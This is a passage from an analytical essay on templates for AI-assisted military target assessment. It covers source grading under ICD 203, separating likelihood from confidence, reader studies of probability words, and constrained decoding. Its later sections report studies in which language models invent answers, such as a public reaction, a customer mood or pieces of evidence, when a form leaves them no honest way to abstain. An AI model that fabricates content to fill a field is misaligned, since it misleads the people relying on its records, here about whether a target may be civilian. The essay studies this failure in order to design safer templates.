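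ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement that covers the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which sources matter most, and where they conflict. No row of an evidence table does this. For Building 12, the statement might be "The two best sources conflict, and the one that supports military use is 12 years old." This would be a better opening for the rationale field than most of what a model might otherwise write there.

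ICD 206 lets analysts send a product without full sourcing when they cannot feasibly include it in time, for example in a crisis or in time-sensitive or unit-level military operations. They then have 30 days to reissue the product with its sources, by which point the strike may be weeks in the past. The directive also covers only the types of product that agencies designate, so it does not automatically apply to target recommendations.

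Both directives date from January 2015, according to *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Later amendments to ICD 203 changed the role of its ombuds, the official who hears complaints about analysis, and required annual training for analysts. They did not change the standards on sources, assumptions, alternatives and gaps. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's public website, dates the latest approval to June 2023. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists both directives, with a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

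### Consistent standards, inconsistent raters

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman published what they believed was the first empirical test of ICD 203. They tested whether different people scoring the same report against the standards reach similar scores. The work was part of a programme funded by the intelligence community's research agency.

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students scored 27 reports on reasoning problems, with three students scoring each report. They used a lightly modified version of ODNI's rating scale, with eight criteria, most of them rated on four levels from poor to excellent. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.29. It is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when scores for the same report vary about as much as scores for different reports.

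A second group of 36 students first spent 45 minutes in twos and threes agreeing on scores for a practice report. They then worked alone on 13 reports from the first experiment. Agreement rose to 0.61 for the ten reports that had three raters, and the correlation with scores from experienced evaluators on the project team rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

This is weak evidence, though Marcoci and colleagues read it as cautiously good news. The 95% confidence interval for the second agreement figure runs from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers had also picked those 13 reports because they produced the lowest agreement the first time, and extreme results tend to move toward the average when measured again. Students who had practised together then rated the same report, so part of the gain could come from an understanding particular to each small group. Professional analysts, who have far more training,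 might do better.

The results for individual criteria are probably more useful than the headline figure. After practice, students agreed more about how well a report expressed uncertainty, handled alternatives and covered implications. They still disagreed substantially about its description of sources, the accuracy of its judgements and the clarity of its logic, which are the qualities a commander would most want checked.

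Training had a negligible effect on people rating alone, and their reliability stayed low, so Marcoci and colleagues recommend that no analyst assess a report alone. ODNI's procedure already has two people agree on a score and a third check it, according to van Gelder, a member of the same research project. If three people each spent ten minutes per target, they would need 500 hours of work between them to assess 1,000 targets, the number on the first day in Iran.

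Van Gelder also reports that raters in a related study said the scale encouraged box-ticking, in which a tired rater gives credit for visible signs of a quality. A report with a section headed "Assumptions" could score well even if it left out the assumption that mattered. Adding up the scores makes this worse, since a report with a glaring logical error can make up the points elsewhere.

None of this shows that following ICD 203 makes judgements more accurate, and Marcoci and colleagues say they did not test this. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines three tests that intelligence services apply (tradecraft, accuracy and usefulness to a decision-maker) and finds all three imperfect.

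Some critics of the directive think it addresses the wrong people, because they blame the failures behind it, the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, mainly on policy-makers. Marcoci and colleagues report that before the Iraq war, the only US intelligence official to have met the informant known as Curve Ball raised doubts about him, and a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said. No source descriptor would have changed that, and the reported decision to bypass warnings about old target data before the Minab strike looks similar.

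### What carries over to a language model

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US intelligence analyst writing at Harvard's Belfer Center, gives an early view of whether an AI tool could meet the nine tradecraft standards. McMahon works out what two of them would require of a generative tool.

Military reporting formats separate information from assumptions and judgements. To follow them, the tool would have to cite documents that an analyst can open, mark exact quotations, and leave out descriptive language unless asked for it. In McMahon's example, a surveillance report describes a suspected spy who drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should list those actions before calling the driving evasive, and cite a source for the idea that such driving suggests counter-surveillance. If a later report shows that somebody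 else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusions. The phrase "improved perimeter security" in the fluent paragraph about Building 12 also fails to separate information from judgement.

The second standard, analysis of alternatives, would require the tool to give plausible alternatives to its main judgement, state the assumptions behind each, and explain why each is weaker.

McMahon thought that AI tools might well meet these conditions but reported no tests. The ratings by Nias and colleagues are only indirect evidence, because their prompts did not ask for sources. Following the format is probably the easy part for current models. A model can easily produce an assumptions section for every building, so a harder test is needed to detect box-ticking. It would use cases where the researchers already know which assumption the conclusion depends on, and score whether the model identifies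 it.

A model that has learned from human reports may have picked up the human habit of grading information B2. A staff can easily check for this by counting the grades. If three-quarters of the rows have the same grade, the grade column isn't helping anybody choose what to verify.

McMahon also proposed amending ICD 203 to require analysts to rely on their own independent judgement when they use generative AI, and to be able to explain their reasoning and evidence. The directive does not currently mention AI. In December 2024, however, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for open-source and commercial information that covers how to cite generative AI, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source in its own right and requires analysts to give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. When a provider passes on somebody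 else's data, the citation should also identify the original owner and any changes to the data.

When a model fills in an evidence table, its summary should be graded separately from the original source, because it is a new report from a new source. Suppose the school directory is correct 95% of the time and a model copies its entries correctly 97% of the time. The row is then right about 92% of the time. Across 1,000 buildings with four rows each, the model would introduce about 120 copying errors, all listed under grades given to other sources.

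The number transfers even less well than the letter because it applies to a specific claim. "A store by the wall" might deserve a 3. If the model shortens this to "Building 12", it makes a stronger claim that nobody has graded, and keeping the old 3 beside it would make that claim look vetted.

A template could keep the original grade next to the exact passage it rates, and record the model, its version and the prompt separately. If software finds the quoted passage word for word in the original document, the risk of a copying error mostly disappears and the source's reliability letter can stand. Someone must still judge the credibility number against the other evidence, and check that the sentence before the quotation doesn't reverse its meaning.

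A staff might also want to give the model its own reliability letter. To do so, the staff would need a record of how often that model had correctly summarised that kind of document. Since Maven's users can switch between models, each newly installed one would have to start at F, the grade for a source whose reliability cannot be judged.

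## Why should likelihood and confidence be separate fields?

Source grades apply to one report at a time. Likelihood and confidence apply to the judgement an analyst draws from all the reports together, and a simple count shows how one can be high while the other is low.

Suppose a database lists a building as military, but the building has a new fence and a separate street entrance. Two analysts check how many earlier buildings with both features had passed to civilian use. One finds seven out of ten, and the other finds seventy out of a hundred. Both would put the likelihood that this building is in civilian use at 70%.

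They should not be equally sure of that figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of underlying rates that fit a count reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Adding one case changes the observed share by (x − p)/(n + 1), where x is 1 if the new building is civilian and 0 if it is military.

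| | 7 of 10 | 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of civilian use | 70% | 70% |
| 95% interval | 40% to 89% | 60% to 78% |
| After one more civilian building | 72.7% | 70.3% |
| After one more military building | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Military buildings in a row that would bring it down to 50% | 4 | 40 |

If a staff takes buildings off its target list when the likelihood of civilian use is at least 65%, one new military case would reverse the decision based on ten buildings, while it would take eight to reverse the decision based on a hundred.

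The interval accounts only for sampling error. It would still run from 60% to 78% if all hundred buildings were in another country, and the analyst with ten local cases might then have the better estimate. A confidence field therefore has to cover how relevant the evidence is to the case, as well as how much of it there is.

### Probability words and the separation rule

Intelligence services mostly express likelihood in words. In ICD 203, ODNI gives analysts two sets of terms for seven bands of likelihood and requires a disclaimer from anyone who mixes the sets. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

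| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
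| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The scales look alike, but a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between two terms at a boundary, but an estimate of exactly 50% has no term. The interval from the hundred buildings fits inside the American "likely" band. The interval from the ten buildings reaches into four bands, from "unlikely" to "very likely", which the word "likely" alone would not show.

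ICD 203 separates confidence from likelihood. Analysts may base a confidence level on their understanding of the topic and on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that Building 12 is probably a school" breaks this rule, and readers can't easily tell whether "low" weakens "probably" or describes the evidence. Two sentences would comply: "Building 12 is probably a school. Our confidence is low because nobody has confirmed the school's address." Separate fields in a template also keep the two apart, although a model could still combine them in the rationale.

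The rule that analysts state probability and confidence separately came from senior officials' frustration with confusing confidence statements, according to a National Intelligence University paper (2024) completed around 2019. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, gave this instruction to analysts who wrote for the president's daily brief. ODNI extended it to the whole intelligence community in 2015.

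Separate scores for likelihood and confidence predate language models. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976. The percentage gave the probability that a judgement was valid, and a letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the trial.

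The British system also rates confidence as high, moderate or low, but it specifies more of what goes into the rating. Analysts assess the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For Building 12, that explanation would cover much of what the template puts under "Gaps" and "Next check", which the staff would have to work out for themselves if they were given only a rating of "low".

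### What does "confidence" mean?

Separate fields help only if people agree on what goes in each. In *Looking at the Fine Print* (January 2008), Kristan Wheaton, who then taught intelligence studies at Mercyhurst University, examined the US national estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. It stated "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Wheaton tried three readings of that phrase: how sure the analysts felt, a synonym for "very likely", and something like a pollster's margin of error. The third seemed closest to the official definition, but a margin of error has to apply to an estimate, and the sentence gave no estimate of likelihood.

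Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide the concept differently. They think an analyst can have a sound basis for an estimate in three senses, and that each affects decisions in its own way. The template already has a place for most of this:

| Meaning of confidence | What it measures | Building 12 | Place in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | How far the estimate depends on this case and not on prior assumptions | Poor: assumed rates do much of the work | Source grades and dates |
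| Range of reasonable opinion | How widely sensible estimates could differ | About 0.05 to 0.40 for military use | None, unless the designer adds a range |
| Responsiveness to new information | How far feasible further work could move the estimate | High: a weekday photograph might settle it | Gaps and next check |

The range for Building 12 comes from varying the invented rates in the earlier calculation. Treating the fence and the school listing as evidence half as strong gives 39%, and treating them as twice as strong gives about 4%.

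More data usually strengthens the evidence, narrows the range of opinion and makes the estimate less likely to change with further study, but these don't always go together. Climate scientists may have good evidence from detailed simulations and still reach different answers because they use different models. When the question is whether two countries will go to war within a decade, the evidence is weak and opinions vary widely, yet another month of study would hardly change the estimate.

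Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that, in classical decision theory, someone who must choose now should treat two 70% estimates identically even if they differ in confidence, because either way the claim has a 30% chance of being false. They argue for a confidence field because officials can often wait, and because many people think it wrong to cause harm without concrete evidence, however likely the justification seems.

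In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts could not find the programme's other parts, so he gave this judgement with low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting carried little risk.

The head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama asked for more intelligence collection in autumn 2010. By the following spring, the agencies had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and each week of delay raised the risk that the occupants would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the only major element of uncertainty that had changed was responsiveness, meaning how much new information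 could shift the estimate, and that this change was decisive. Because this account relies partly on officials' memoirs, it is better as an illustration than as proof of why Obama acted when he did.

### The National War College experiment

In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. Most were American military officers; 32% came from civilian agencies and 12% were foreign officers. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points. They also varied whether analysts had a little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

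All four pieces of information affected the answers. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on support for acting, and reliability narrowly missed (p = 0.06). Responsiveness mattered most for whether to wait, where its effect was twice as large as on any of the other three questions. The average support for gathering more information, on a seven-point scale, was:

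| | Further work could change the assessment | Further work is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were noticeably less inclined to wait only when the analysts both agreed and expected to learn little more. Friedman and Zeckhauser interpret this as a sensible two-step rule in which officials first ask whether waiting would bring new information and, if not, whether the analysts agree.

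The table can also support a simpler display, because three of the four averages are close together and one warning flag would have separated the responses almost as well. But the flag would not have shown staff what to do next. They should task a satellite if new information could help, but if the analysts disagree about evidence they already have, someone should ask them why.

A second experiment tested whether people could produce these ratings, not just read them. A thousand online participants with no special expertise made political forecasts and rated each one on all three kinds of confidence, using five-point scales. They gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences varied consistently by question, which random clicking would not produce. For example, participants thought that they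 had plenty of reliable evidence about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, but that reasonable people could disagree.

The experiment suggests that a single label of low, moderate or high discards information that professionals would use. It does not show that three ratings lead to better decisions. The officials read short invented cases with no time pressure, and the experiment did not compare the three statements with a single label.

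### Do readers understand the likelihood field?

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Some saw only the words, while others could click through to the ICD 203 table, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets. The main score was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of the two ranges. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so a reader who takes it to mean 1–15% shares 10 of 19 points and scores 53%.

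Two years later, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) added a format with numbers alone. The 1,202 participants, from an online panel in the United States and Canada, read one forecast that used NATO's scale, where "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%.

| Study | Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
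|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues | Words only | 32% | 59% |
| | Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| | Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| | Words with range in brackets | 66% | 82% |
| Mandel and Irwin | Words only | 40% | 40% |
| | Words with range | 72% | 69% |
| | Range only | 75% | 69% |

The overlap figures cannot be compared between the studies, because Mandel and Irwin did not penalise readers for giving a narrower range than the official one. Within each study, numbers beside the judgement helped readers a lot, but a key they had to open helped very little. Only 47% of participants given a link clicked it, and those who did opened the table for an average of two of the eight sentences. Adding words to numbers brought no measurable benefit.

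In Mandel and Irwin's study, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50% when participants saw only words. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people have trouble translating probability words into numbers at all. I think the scenario may have contributed, since the forecast was that half of a group of civilians would survive or die, and "half" was the only quantity in the words-only version. When Wintle and colleagues asked about the words without any context, the average answers were 22% for "unlikely" and 75% for "likely".

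The better formats were also far from perfect. About three in ten of Mandel and Irwin's participants gave a best estimate outside a range shown on their screen. Both studies used members of the public. Trained officers may do better, although Samet's captains also assigned very different probabilities to the same source grade.

If a template shows both a word and a number, the number should probably come first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues in which readers gave most weight to whichever came first. Readers gave more answers at the extreme low end for "Unlikely (20% chance)" than for "20% chance (unlikely)".

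These experiments tested likelihood but not confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022) wrote in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* that little research had examined how intelligence professionals interpret confidence levels.

### The case against two scores

The most thorough criticism of confidence levels comes from inside US intelligence, in the National Intelligence University paper. According to the paper, years of revised guidance never settled what the levels mean. Agencies used different criteria, most products seemed to default to "moderate", and the 2015 rule separating confidence from likelihood did not end the confusion. Critics cited in the paper also say that confidence levels belong in statistics and give a false sense of precision. The paper's options include improving the guidance, reworking the concept and scrapping the levels.

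The paper's most fundamental objection is that the same facts determine both likelihood and confidence. It calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow but that the analysts have low confidence in this judgement. Yet Hayden's briefing on al-Kibar had nearly that form.

A near-certain likelihood can make sense alongside low confidence, depending on where the likelihood comes from. An analyst who starts with no view and learns only from comparable cases would need 18 in a row with the same outcome to reach 95% under Laplace's rule, (n + 1)/(n + 2). Low confidence would be odd after that much evidence. But an analyst can also start out nearly certain. A doctor who has run no tests may correctly tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely, because few people have it.

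High likelihood with low confidence may be the most important combination to display in a target record. If 95% of a database's entries are right, a model that has seen only a building's entry will report a high likelihood of military use, even for the few buildings that are now schools. That likelihood can be reasonable on average, but a reader could learn from the confidence field that nobody has looked at this particular building for years.

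Both fields can be criticized for false precision. The UK government uses words for likelihood partly because readers might take a figure such as 55% as more exact than the evidence allows. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk, replies in an article on the National Academies website that decision-makers who aren't told how shaky the evidence is must guess, and may guess wrong. Replacing a number with a word doesn't make the estimate more precise, and the reading experiments show that words add imprecision of their own.

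Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information, contrary to critics' fears. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the weakest forecasters. Filling in a numerical field may therefore pose more risk than reading one. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, also found consistent overconfidence. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes this overconfidence as common to civilians and officers, men and women, and Americans and foreigners.

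Resistance to numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put scores out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Analysts objected at first but got used to the practice, and they paid more attention to the judgements they were making.

Another option is to replace both scores with one numerical range. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the data from Wintle and colleagues, suggests dropping the words so that a range can express the analyst's own uncertainty. Readers can easily mistake the range in "likely (55–80%)" for that uncertainty, when it only defines the word "likely". For Building 12, "0.15, plausible range 0.05 to 0.40" would be clearer than "very unlikely, low confidence". But it doesn't explain why the range is so wide or whether a photograph would narrow it,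 so a short confidence statement beside it is still useful. Unlike CETaS's single rating, the range and statement together would keep the estimate separate from the reasons for doubting it.

### The model's uncertainty and the analyst's

A language model's score of 0.9 is also ambiguous because it might describe the model's output or the world. It could be the model's estimated probability that it copied the directory correctly, the share of runs in which it gives the same answer, or its estimated probability that Building 12 is a school. Only the last of these belongs in the likelihood field.

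*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews several kinds of uncertainty that analysts face when working with such models. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no further information can remove. Uncertainty about where a missile launcher will be tomorrow may be partly aleatoric, because it may depend on a decision its crew hasn't made yet. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Whether the navy uses Building 12 today is already settled, so a photograph can reduce an analyst's uncertainty about it. Interaction uncertainty arises when people and machines misunderstand each other's goals or messages, as when a staff asks what a building is and the model answers from a record of what it was in 2014.

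People react differently to "I am certain" and "It is uncertain", according to research that Dreslin and Baweja cite. When a model writes "I am 90% certain", a reader might reasonably read this as an expert's estimate about the building, but the number may reflect only how consistently the model produces the sentence.

Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them model outputs with uncertainty in different formats. The study was still awaiting ethics approval in July 2025, so the report has no results on how analysts read these scores. How analysts read a model's scores is a separate question from whether the scores match outcomes.

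A system could easily fill the confidence field with the wrong kind of evidence by misusing the calculation with ten and a hundred buildings. Suppose software runs the same question about Building 12 through a model a hundred times, and the output is "military" in seventy runs. The Wilson interval is again 60% to 78%, but it now describes how often the model gives that answer. All hundred runs may have used the same 2014 entry, and another thousand would narrow the interval without adding any new evidence about the building.

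## How is a model made to fill in a template, and what does it cost?

The simplest method is to describe the template in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. Software usually needs the answer in JSON, a text format of named fields and values, so that it can sort records by date or likelihood. Even GPT-4o, the best model tested in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025), broke the requested schema in 13% of cases and wrote text that software could not read as JSON in another 8%.

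The second method adds a program that compares the output with the schema and, if it finds an error, sends the output back to the model with the error message. If a fifth of attempts fail and each retry is independent, a batch of 1,000 target records would contain about 200 failures after one attempt, 40 after two and 8 after three. In practice more would remain, because a field that causes an error once will often cause it again. Retries can also use many tokens. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), one weak model used 37,705 without getting anything right. A less visible problem is that a model told its confidence field is empty will probably supply a value, although it has no more evidence than before.

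The third method is constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every next token that would break the schema. The same weak model reached 75% accuracy this way, using 4,440 tokens. The software needs access to the model's token probabilities, which hosting companies don't give their customers, as *Prove What You Can* (2026) points out. Several of these companies therefore enforce the schema themselves. OpenAI promises in its developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, that the model won't leave out a required field or use a value the schema doesn't list. The exceptions are answers that reach the length limit and safety refusals, which could easily occur when the subject is a strike.

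### Masking, token by token

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a short loop. For the confidence field of the Building 12 template, it works like this:

1. A designer writes the schema, which allows "low", "moderate" or "high".
2. The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the text.
3. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and everything written so far.
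4. The software masks the tokens that the grammar forbids at this point, which sets their probabilities to zero.
5. It renormalises the rest, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 100% again.
6. It draws one token from the new probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest, and adds it to the text. The loop then returns to step 3 until the record is complete.

As a formula, the new probability of token t is

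P′(t) = P(t) / Z if the grammar allows t, and 0 if it does not

where Z is the total probability the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the model has read the four sources on Building 12 and reaches the confidence field. For simplicity, each possible answer is a single token:

| Answer | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 25% |
| Moderate | 10% | 50% |
| High | 5% | 25% |
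| Unknown | 80% | 0% (not in the schema) |

Here Z is 0.20, so each allowed answer becomes five times as likely. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "moderate" every time. The reader would see the same word if the model were 95% sure of it, and the record doesn't show the 80% on "unknown". A staff that runs its own model could save Z for each field and flag the low values. Some of these would be false alarms, since Z also falls when the model was about to write "Moderate" with a capital letter.

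Masking also filters one token at a time, without accounting for what the model would write next. Suppose the schema offers "not applicable" as a fourth option. The model puts 80% on "not", mostly because it would continue with "assessed", and the other three options share the remaining 20%. The grammar allows "not" but then blocks "assessed", leaving only "applicable". The output is therefore "not applicable" 80% of the time, even if the model gave that phrase a probability of only 0.8%. Sampling from whole valid answers would produce it with probability 0.8 / 20.8, or about 4%. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that doing this exactly is intractable, so tools that attempt it rely on approximations.

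How a template affects computing time depends mostly on the software that enforces it. On one set of medium-sized schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 17 milliseconds per token for a small model without constraints, 47 with a tool called Outlines and 8 with one called Guidance. Guidance was faster than no constraints because it writes tokens itself wherever the grammar leaves only one choice, such as a field's name. At these rates, a 600-token record would take about 10 seconds without constraints, 28 with Outlines (plus 8 to prepare the grammar) and 5 with Guidance. All of these times are very short compared with the two hours a person might need to verify a target.

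### Fields that turn ignorance into a judgement

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when a form has no place for the honest answer. The inputs didn't contain enough information to answer the question. One was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe the public's reaction in prose, in a form where every field allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in a form with required fields that allowed neither.

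| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In a form with a way out | In a form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% because it refused to fill in the form at all, which a targeting system would register as a crash. Opus also mostly refused.

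Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent a reaction. That is hard to dispute for GPT-5.5, but most of the other models already invented one in prose, so the form could do little to increase invention. The result is still a warning, because GPT-5.5 was among the most careful models in prose, and a staff that tested it only in prose would have trusted it.

The type of field strongly affected whether the model invented an answer. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. The form required it to choose the customer's mood from a list, and it invented one in 20 of 20 cases. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A list of permitted values makes a confidence field easy to sort and compare, but it also leaves the model no room to express doubt.

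Instructions in the prompt may not stop a model from inventing answers to fill a template. Telling the models not to infer sentiment cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%, but it made no difference for four of the six models when the form gave them no way to decline to answer. Each model had only ten trials.

Some designers deliberately make the problem worse to keep their software running. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to fill a required field they can't read with the schema's default or, if there is none, the first permitted value. A designer might well list the values for the last column of Building 12's evidence table as "supports", "contradicts" and "unclear". If the schema set no default, an illegible source would then count as support for military use.

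Giving a model an explicit option to abstain often stops it from inventing content to fill a template. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) asked a model for between one and ten pieces of evidence, and it invented 7.4 on average. With the option to abstain, it listed none in 49 of 50 runs. But the open-weight models Usman tested rarely used the option, even when constrained decoding made it available at every step. In about 200 trials, five of them never used it on the three fields that mattered. A staff therefore has to test each model on cases with no answer before relying on the option.

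Models can also make the opposite error and answer "unknown" when they know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took two-answer questions on which models had chosen "unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to bias rather than inability. But if the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third of them (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). On that assumption, roughly two-thirds of the abstentions were justified, and losing the other third seems acceptable for a target record.

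One "unknown" is probably not enough, because missing information has different causes. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes a field with a value, a field that is explicitly empty (null) and a field that is absent from the output. If the document has a value and the model leaves the field out, the error is an omission; if the document has none and the model supplies one, it is an invention. A targeting template also needs to show whether anybody looked:

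| Entry for "civilian listings" | Meaning | What the staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Primary school, same street" | Somebody searched and found this | Check the exact address |
| "Searched, none found" | Somebody searched without result | Consider how complete the listings are |
| "Not assessed" | Nobody searched | Search |
| Null | The tool returned no value, for an unstated reason | Find out why |

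### Does it matter which field comes first?

A language model writes from beginning to end, and each token depends only on the text before it. The likelihood can therefore depend on the written rationale only if the rationale comes first in the template. If the likelihood comes first, the model produces a number, such as 0.15, and then writes reasons to go with it.

The answer can end up before the reasons by accident. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a "reason" and an "answer" in JSON on a word puzzle, and it put the answer first in every response. Leaving out the reasons can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o hard mathematics problems, and it solved 17% when the form had only an answer field and 59% when the form also had one field for reasoning.

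Putting the reasons first is not always better, though. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), a model that marked essays did better when it gave the mark before the explanation, and its explanations were better too. Perhaps marking an essay is more like forming an overall impression than doing a calculation. The improvement in the explanations is less convincing, because one of the criteria was how well they justified the mark, which favours explanations written to fit it.

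A bad argument can also skew a score that the model writes after its rationale. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 to 5, with and without a short argument by GPT-4o. The arguments contained no new evidence, but an argument for a wrong answer raised the average rating by 0.8 to 1.0 points, and an argument against a right one lowered it by 1.1 to 1.7. GPT-4o was told to argue for one side, so a model's own balanced reasoning might skew the score less. But if the rationale for Building 12 opens with "improved perimeter security", the likelihood that follows will probably be too high.

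*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes an order of steps that should limit both problems when models judge texts. The model first writes short notes with passages from the source, and the software locks the notes. The model then scores each candidate from the notes alone, ranks the candidates, and must refer to the notes to justify the ranking. For Building 12, the model would first write the evidence rows, each with the observation before the "supports" or "contradicts" label. It would then list the gaps, give the likelihood and confidence, make the recommendation, and write a rationale that cites the rows.

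This doesn't conflict with the military rule of putting the conclusion first, because software can display the fields in any order. The commander would read "Hold and verify" at the top of the page, even though the model wrote it near the end. The order of the fields should matter less for models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, since every field then comes after some reasoning.

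### Do templates make models reason worse?

Tam and colleagues started this dispute in 2024. They gave five models mathematics problems and puzzles and found that accuracy fell under format restrictions, usually more under stricter ones. On school-level mathematics, Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 87% in plain text to 23% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. But 60% of its JSON answers on this task had parsing errors, which could explain most of the drop. Parsing errors make other results harder to explain. LLaMA 3 8B, for example, lost 38 points on a word puzzle with almost no such errors. Strict formats often helped on classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses. Grading a source is a similar task, but estimating the likelihood for Building 12 takes several steps of reasoning.

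In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied to Tam and colleagues on behalf of .txt, which sells tools for structured generation. Kurt's best objection was that they had used different prompts for the two conditions. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON, a schema or any particular tool. With matched prompts and LLaMA 3 8B, Kurt found that structure slightly improved results on all three tasks, for example from 73% to 77% on the word puzzle. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and a gain of four points on 150 questions could easily be chance, but the prompts were indeed flawed. Geng and colleagues later followed Kurt's setup with a newer small model and four tools, and accuracy either stayed level or rose by up to about four points.

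There is also a mathematical argument that masking alone does no harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that if the schema allows the correct answer Y and the reasoning before it stays the same, then

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y)

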